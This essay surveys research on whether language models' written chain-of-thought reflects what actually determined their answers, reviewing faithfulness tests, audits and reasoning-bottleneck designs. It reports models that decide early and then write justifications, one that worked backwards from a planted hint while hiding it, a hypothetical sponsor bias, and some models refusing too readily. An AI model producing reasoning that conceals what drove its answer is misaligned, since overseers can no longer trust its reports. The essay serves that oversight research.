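Wang and colleagues trained small transformers on arithmetic modulo 97 and showed how a model can learn to skip written steps. They put random errors into some of the problems and some of the middle steps. When errors in the middle steps were rare, the networks computed the solution from the middle step. Once those errors passed a threshold, the networks increasingly computed it from the original problem.

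In one run, with errors in 1% of problems and 10% of middle steps, a network went through both kinds of reasoning. It first learned the format and then followed the middle step. Later, when the problem and the middle step disagreed, it spread its prediction almost evenly over all 97 numbers. By the end of training it ignored the middle step. Ignoring it predicted the training data better, because the problem had become the more reliable guide.

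When the middle steps in the training data contain no errors, using them and skipping them both fit the data perfectly, yet the networks learned to use them. Wang and colleagues attribute this to a preference for simpler rules, since getting the answer from the middle step takes one operation and getting it directly from the problem takes two. With longer problems, it took more errors before the networks began to skip the middle step. On this account, a network reasons step by step because it is easier, and enough training on unreliable steps can overcome that preference.

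They also report that shortcuts in the problem encourage skipping, but the test behind this claim is flawed. In some of the shortcut problems, the last operation is multiplication by 0, so the answer is 0 whatever the middle step is. When the researchers changed the middle step, even a network that always followed it would still answer 0 and be counted as unfaithful.

These experiments cover only training by next-token prediction. *RFEval* (Han, Lee and Do, 2026) compared versions of the same model before and after reinforcement learning. It started each model's reasoning with a flawed argument and let the model continue. A response counted as faithful if the flawed argument changed the reasoning, the answer or both, and if the reasoning and answer either agreed or the model explained why they differed. MiMo-7B scored 60.1% after training on worked examples and 46.3% after further reinforcement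 learning. For Olmo-3-7B, the score fell from 61.4% to 50.9%.

Part of this fall may reflect an improvement. A model that openly identifies the planted flaw and returns to its original conclusion fails the test, because neither its conclusion nor its answer has changed. However, disagreement between the reasoning and the answer was a more common cause of failure. Reinforcement learning doesn't lower the score in every case. MiMo scored 58.7% after reinforcement learning without the worked examples, close to the untrained model's 59.3%.

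Boppana and colleagues argue that because reinforcement learning mainly rewards correct answers, it gives a model some reason to keep its text relevant and accurate but none to disclose that it settled on an answer early. Directly rewarding consistency between reasoning and answer may not help. In *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought Consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs* (2026), models that read images earned credit only when the answer was correct and the reasoning supported it. They learned to follow captions or reasoning supplied in the prompt, an easy way to satisfy both conditions.

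### When an early answer is only a leaning

A defender of written reasoning can reply that a predictable answer is still undecided if the text can change it. Boppana and colleagues describe a question about what a line of code prints in Python 3. R1 at first favoured the Python 2 answer, and the probe's confidence in that answer rose to 90%. At the 38th step, R1 wrote about the difference between the versions, and both the text and the probe switched to another answer. Cox and colleagues' results on anachronisms also support this reply, because an opposing argument changed 68% of the answers even though they were almost perfectly predictable.

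However, the researchers wrote the opposing argument, so the model's response to it doesn't show whether the model would ever write such an argument itself. How often a model's own text changes its answer is more relevant. In *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026) stopped Qwen3 4B after each sentence of its reasoning and made it answer. The answer changed at some point in only 32% of queries, and the model wrote another 760 tokens on average after the last change. When the task was to choose a tool, the answer almost never changed.

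Those later tokens may still be part of the reasoning. Someone who suspects an answer and then checks it is still reasoning, provided the check would have caught a mistake. Stopping the model early saved about 500 tokens per query but lowered accuracy by 2%, so the later text did sometimes help. Lewis-Lim and colleagues found that reasoning models rarely changed their answers, but when they did, they corrected a mistake more often than chat models did.

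The evidence is less reassuring for decisions about harmful requests. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) reports that a short opening stretch of reasoning usually settled whether a model would comply, and that later reasoning rarely reversed that decision. Reasoning made some models comply too readily and another refuse too readily, and no model consistently improved on both problems.

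### When only the second link matters

Some users don't need to know how the model arrived at its written reasoning. Suppose a hospital's system writes down a patient's weight and calculates a dose from it, and a nurse corrects a wrong weight in the text. With a bottleneck, the answering part can't go back to the wrong figure in the question, so the correction can affect the dose. A fact that the system looks up and adds to the text can affect the answer in the same way. For these uses, the text-to-answer link is enough, as long as the answering part uses the words in their ordinary sense.

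Correcting every false statement in a model's reasoning isn't enough to tell a rejected job applicant whether their age counted against them, because a bias could have determined which true statements the model wrote.

Adding more stages doesn't solve this problem, because some part of the system always has to read the question first. Suppose one part reads the question and writes notes, a second writes the reasoning from those notes alone, and a third answers. If the notes contain the whole question, the second part can still work out the answer before it writes the reasoning. If the first part leaves something out of the notes, that omission may already have determined the answer.

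### Testing the link from computation to text

Showing that the written reasoning reports what determined an answer requires changing the internal cause and checking whether the text changes with it. Finding an internal state that predicts the answer is only a first step. *ChainSearch* (2026) used probes to predict whether a model's final answer would be correct, reaching an AUC of about 0.94 by the end of the reasoning, but it warns that a direction that predicts success may not be the best one for steering.

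A convincing experiment would change the model's internal state before or during the reasoning, then let the model write freely without directly altering the answer tokens. If the state represents the professor's opinion, strengthening it should make the text give that opinion more weight, and the answer should follow from the new text. If the answer changes but the text still cites only fingerprints and train times, the reasoning is not faithful. The researcher would also need to change things the text doesn't mention and confirm that these changes don't affect the answer.

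Kudo and colleagues meet part of this standard for small sums, because replacing the states behind B changed the digit the model wrote for B. For a hiring decision, nobody has a complete list of the internal causes to test.

None of the structures proposed so far enforces this link for a neural network that writes prose. They restrict what each part can read, but not how it turns what it reads into what it writes. Interchange intervention training shapes that process, but only for roles that someone specified in advance, and only to the extent that the training works. A program run by an interpreter comes closest, because the steps in the code are the computation the interpreter carries out, but how the model chose that code remains as hidden as the judge's decision.

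## Can tests after the fact establish that reasoning is faithful?

No design yet guarantees that a model's written reasoning reflects what determined its answer, so anyone who wants to know has to test for it. An audit can examine only a sample of questions, and its result is only as reliable as the test it uses.

### What 1,000 clean tests show

Suppose a model's reasoning is unfaithful on a share p of questions, and an auditor tests 1,000 questions drawn at random. If the test never misses a failure, the chance that all 1,000 pass is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰. This chance is 5% when

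p = 1 − 0.05^(1/1000) ≈ 0.003.

A higher failure rate would make a clean result even less likely, so the auditor can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 0.3%. Basu and Chakraborty measured a rate near zero on 500 examples and give a range of 0 to about 0.7%. The bound is inversely proportional to the number of tests, so lowering it to one in a million would take about 3 million tests. At a rate just under 0.3%, a service that answers a million questions a day would give nearly 3,000 unfaithful answers daily.

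The bound also applies only to questions drawn in the same way as the test sample. Suppose a model favours a sponsor's product whenever a user asks about it, which happens in one question in 100,000. A random sample of 1,000 questions has about a 1% chance of including one. An auditor will almost certainly miss the bias unless they already suspect it and ask about the product directly. A reasoning bottleneck blocks the shortcut around the written reasoning on every question, including these, though the part that writes the reasoning could still favour the product.

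If the test catches only half of all failures, 1,000 clean results put an upper bound of about 0.6% on the failure rate, instead of the 0.3% they would give if it caught every failure. If nobody knows what share the test catches, the clean results give no bound.

### Testing the tests

To judge how well a test works, researchers need cases where they already know whether the reasoning is faithful. *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods* (2022) defined a test's diagnosticity as the probability that it gives the more faithful of two explanations the higher score, so a test that scored explanations at random would have a diagnosticity of 0.5.

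*A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) creates pairs of faithful and unfaithful explanations by changing the facts a model has learned. In one example, one copy of the model learns that Rihanna is a researcher and another learns that she is a lawyer. Both copies should answer no when asked whether she is a singer, but for different reasons. An explanation that mentions research is faithful to the first copy and unfaithful to the second, so a good measure of faithfulness should score it higher than one that mentions law when applied to the first copy.

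The preprint of February 2025 reports these scores for simple facts of this kind:

| Test | Qwen2.5 7B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Replacing the reasoning with dots | 0.824 | 0.280 |
| Cutting the reasoning short | 0.752 | 0.416 |
| Planting a mistake | 0.493 | 0.405 |
| Paraphrasing | 0.561 | 0.563 |

The dots test picked the right explanation 82% of the time on one model and 28% on the other. No measure beat chance on all four tasks with both models. In the more favourable published version, from November 2025, Zaman and Srivastava rank the dots test best overall, though results still vary with the task and model.

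The known cases are not entirely certain either. The main experiments changed the model's beliefs by putting new facts in its prompt, and they used explanations that the model hadn't written. Zaman and Srivastava checked whether each copy assigned a higher probability to its own explanation than to the other copy's. It nearly always did for simple facts, but less than half the time for a task about analogies, so the answer key for that task may be wrong.

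Another approach is to ask people whether the reasoning is faithful. *FaithCoT-Bench* (2025) compared tests with experts' labels on logic questions, using a score on which 0 is chance agreement and 100 is perfect agreement. The test that plants mistakes in the reasoning scored between 6 and 30, depending on the model, and the one that removes steps scored between −8 and 15.

*Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi, 2026) used a later release of the same labels to examine a removal measure, which averages how much the answer's probability changes when one step is missing. The measure scored faithful reasoning above unfaithful reasoning only 34.9% of the time, so reversing its rankings would have made it more accurate. Among correct answers, reasoning that people judged faithful averaged 0.230, and reasoning they judged to be a justification after the fact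 averaged 0.405.

Angdembay and colleagues suggest that a model can work out the answer again when a step is missing if it solved the problem, but not if it wrote an argument towards a fixed answer. On this account, a low removal score may indicate competence.

The human labels also have weaknesses. Annotators probably knew which answers were wrong, and 69% of the reasoning they called unfaithful led to wrong answers (52% in an earlier release). Whether an answer was wrong predicted the labels at least as well as any automatic measure did. A language model prompted to act as a judge did better, but it read the same text as the annotators. Their agreement may show only that both found the same arguments plausible, and Jacovi and Goldberg warned against confusing plausibility with faithfulness.

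Other researchers avoid relying on human opinion by building tasks in which the output reveals what the model must have computed. Gur-Arieh, Marasović and Geva found, according to Angdembay and colleagues, that measures based on altering the text did worse than chance on such tasks. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (Liu, Zhang and Lei, 2026) reports a better result for a new measure that estimates how much each step depends on earlier text that doesn't logically support it. The measure responded as intended when the researchers planted hidden dependence of this kind.

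*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that known cases of this sort are specific to particular tasks. A measure that succeeds on them may fail on a legal question, where nobody can construct the answer key. The paper adds that training a model to do well on one measure may not improve its score on another. A developer should also check a measure before training against it, because the measure can be wrong. Jia and colleagues' necessity measure, for example, ranked two models in the wrong order.

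### When the test changes the model

Many tests also give a model input that it never receives in ordinary use. A reasoning model normally answers after completing its own reasoning, but a tester may cut that reasoning off in the middle of a calculation, replace it with dots or insert an error in someone else's wording. Zaman and Srivastava point out that the model may be unable to interpret a truncated explanation, so a less confident answer may show only that the input was strange.

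Kang, Musker and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger’s CoT*, show how an edit can even turn off the dependence that it is meant to measure. They gave GPT-OSS-20B 256 sums of two three-digit numbers, with the reasoning in a standard form. For 111 + 435, the steps run

111 + 400 = 511, 511 + 30 = 541, 541 + 5 = 546.

An edit might change 511 to 611 in the second step. If the model uses the edited number, the result should become 641. The model followed such edits only 39.3% of the time, averaged over five kinds of step. Even when it only had to copy the finished sum, it ignored the edit about half the time.

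The model may have detected the error, although an auditor could instead conclude that it mostly doesn't use its written steps. When Kang and colleagues let the model continue writing, it openly corrected the error in 44 of the 60 cases they read.

Kang and colleagues then tested whether the model's attention shifts when it detects an edit. They recorded its attention weights on unedited sums and made it use the same weights on edited ones. The table shows how often the middle addition then used the edited number.

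| Attention during the edited run | Followed the edit |
|---|---|
| Free to adjust | 21.1% |
| Fixed to the pattern from other edited runs | 14.7% |
| Fixed to the pattern from unedited runs | 73.3% |

The middle row is a control, since its figure would also have risen if fixing the attention had itself made the model follow the edit. The result suggests that in ordinary use the model often takes its next number from the previous one, but attends elsewhere when the previous number is wrong.

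This evidence comes from one model and a very easy task, and the effect was weaker for most other steps. A run with normal attention and a wrong number is also artificial, since the model would never produce that combination by itself. But the experiment shows that an unchanged answer after an edit is poor evidence that the model ignored its original text.

Changing hidden states instead of words doesn't remove the difficulty. *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2025) recommends activation patching partly to avoid unfamiliar inputs. But when Kang and colleagues changed the number's hidden state instead of the text, the model mostly followed changes made between layers 5 and 19 and mostly kept its original answer when the change came in earlier or later layers. An intervention can also overstate the influence of what it changes, by activating a route that the model doesn't normally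 use.

Testers can reduce these problems by keeping the edited text consistent. If they change 111 to 211 everywhere and update every total that follows from it, the model has no error to notice. The model could have written the edited text for a different sum, and it should give that sum's answer.

### Is leaving out a hint unfaithful?

Hint tests don't alter the model's text, so they avoid the problems that edits cause. Researchers disagree about what it means when the text doesn't mention the hint.

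In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue that nobody should treat written reasoning as an explanation without checking its causal role. They require every step to matter to the conclusion, the conclusion to depend on the steps, and the text to disclose every critical cause, though not every internal computation. They also ask that the steps follow proper standards of reasoning, but less strictly, because a model may itself reason badly.

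In one example, a model received a trigonometry problem with a hint that the answer was 4. It wrote a derivation that passed through the value 0.8 and ended at 4. Researchers traced influences inside the network and found that the model had worked backwards, choosing 0.8 because it would lead to 4. The derivation therefore misrepresents the direction of the calculation rather than just omitting part of it, so adding detail would not correct it.

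Barez and colleagues also had GPT-4o classify 1,000 recent papers on chain of thought, and 217 based a method or a safety argument on the mistaken assumption that the text reflects the model's computation. Among papers on medical AI, 14 of 35 did so.

In December 2025, Zaman and Srivastava replied to an earlier version of that paper with *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*. They argue that any short account of a computation spread across a whole network has to leave things out, so text that omits a hint may be incomplete without being false. They repeated the usual test on three small models, and it classed at least 80% of the reasoning as unfaithful in every setting. They then offered three kinds of evidence against that classification.

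Other tests give different results. Replacing the supposedly unfaithful reasoning with dots changed the answer in more than 20% of cases in many settings, and in 60% of cases in one. Another test trains the model to forget one written step and checks whether its answer changes. For one of the models, at least half of the reasoning texts that could be tested this way counted as faithful.

Sampling more responses makes a model more likely to mention the hint at least once. Researchers sampled 128 responses per question and estimated the chance that at least one of k responses mentions the hint. When the hint was a professor's opinion, this chance reached nearly 90% for Gemma 3 4B with 16 attempts but stayed below 50% for the other two models. It hardly rose for hints hidden in the formatting.

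**The text carries the hint's influence.** Let x be the question, x_h the same question with the hint, and c_h the reasoning that the model wrote after seeing the hint but without mentioning it. If c is its ordinary reasoning and p is the probability of the hinted answer, then

indirect effect = p(x, c_h) − p(x, c).

Both terms use the question without the hint, so any difference must come from the reasoning. With the professor hint, the effect was reliably above zero for all three models on all three question sets.

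The second argument is the weakest. If a model mentions the hint in one response out of ten, the chance of at least one mention in 16 responses is 1 − 0.9¹⁶, or about 81%. But a user normally reads only one response, which would omit the hint nine times out of ten. Zaman and Srivastava attribute much of the omission to tight length limits, but sampling more responses doesn't make any of them longer. They also argue that the flat curves for formatting hints show a difference in kind, but a very low rate of mention per response would produce the same curves.

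Zaman and Srivastava's automated judge is another reason for doubt, since only 36% of the mentions it reported were real and it found only 31% of the real ones. They repeated the dots and forgetting tests on texts with no hint words, and their conclusions held. But false reports would inflate a score that requires only one mention in 16 attempts.

The third argument is much stronger, and it uses only text that the model wrote. It shows that the reasoning helped to cause the answer. But text can do this without revealing what produced it. If a prejudiced judge writes a page that cites only fingerprint evidence, and a clerk bases the verdict on that page, the page causes the verdict but hides the prejudice. The reply supports the link from the text to the answer, while Barez and colleagues mainly question the link from the computation to the text, so both can be right about the same response.

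Barez and colleagues answer the reply in one sentence, saying that hint tests may overstate the problem but that any notable amount of unfaithfulness is dangerous. That is a fair point about medicine or law, but it doesn't address whether an omission counts as unfaithful. Their own standard requires the text to disclose every critical cause, so omitting a decisive hint is unfaithful. Zaman and Srivastava would say the test measures whether a model reports a known influence, but even on that description, the omission is a failure for someone who wants to know whether a professor's opinion changed the answer.

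Testers also have to check that the hint caused the change in the answer. Angdembay and colleagues collected problems that Llama 3.1 8B got wrong without a hint and right with one. When they asked again without the hint, the model solved 59% of them. Because these hints pointed to the correct answer, the model was more likely to switch to the hinted answer by chance than if they had pointed to a wrong one. Asking each question several times without the hint would show how many changes to expect by chance.

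### Checking a design against its diagram

A guarantee by construction avoids the sampling problem, but it applies only to the system as designed, so someone still has to check that the running system matches the design. For example, an engineer might speed up a two-run bottleneck by reusing the hidden states from the first run instead of recomputing them. The answering part would receive the same words as before, but the hidden states would now carry information about the question. The software might also bypass the bottleneck by sending the full question to an ordinary model whenever the answering part returns an error.

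Anyone with access to the software can easily find these faults. A program can record exactly what the answering part receives, compare it with the reasoning text and stop the run if they differ. It can also confirm that the second run started with no stored states, or that an interpreter ran the code and supplied the answer. Such checks can cover every run instead of a sample, and a single mismatch proves the fault. A customer of a closed system can't run these checks and has to rely on the company or an outside inspector.

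Checking that the text is truthful is much harder. Wang and colleagues chose the dots and truncation tests for their masked system because Zaman and Srivastava had rated them among the most reliable. Yet in the preprint, the truncation test scored below chance for Gemma on all four tasks. When such tests are used to show that a system's reasoning matters, their weaknesses also weaken that evidence.

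A bottleneck makes one of the hard checks easier. A tester can check whether the answering part uses words in their ordinary sense by editing the text consistently and seeing whether the answer changes to match. The answering part can't fall back on the question, because it doesn't see it. The tester still has to choose which texts to try, and a passing result applies only to similar texts.

The design doesn't help an auditor find out what led the model to write its reasoning. The auditor still has to vary hints or internal states, as with an ordinary model. Barez and colleagues see some promise in networks trained with most of their connections set to zero, because people can follow their computations more easily. They acknowledge that such a network could still write unfaithful reasoning and would have to be far larger than an ordinary one to perform as well.
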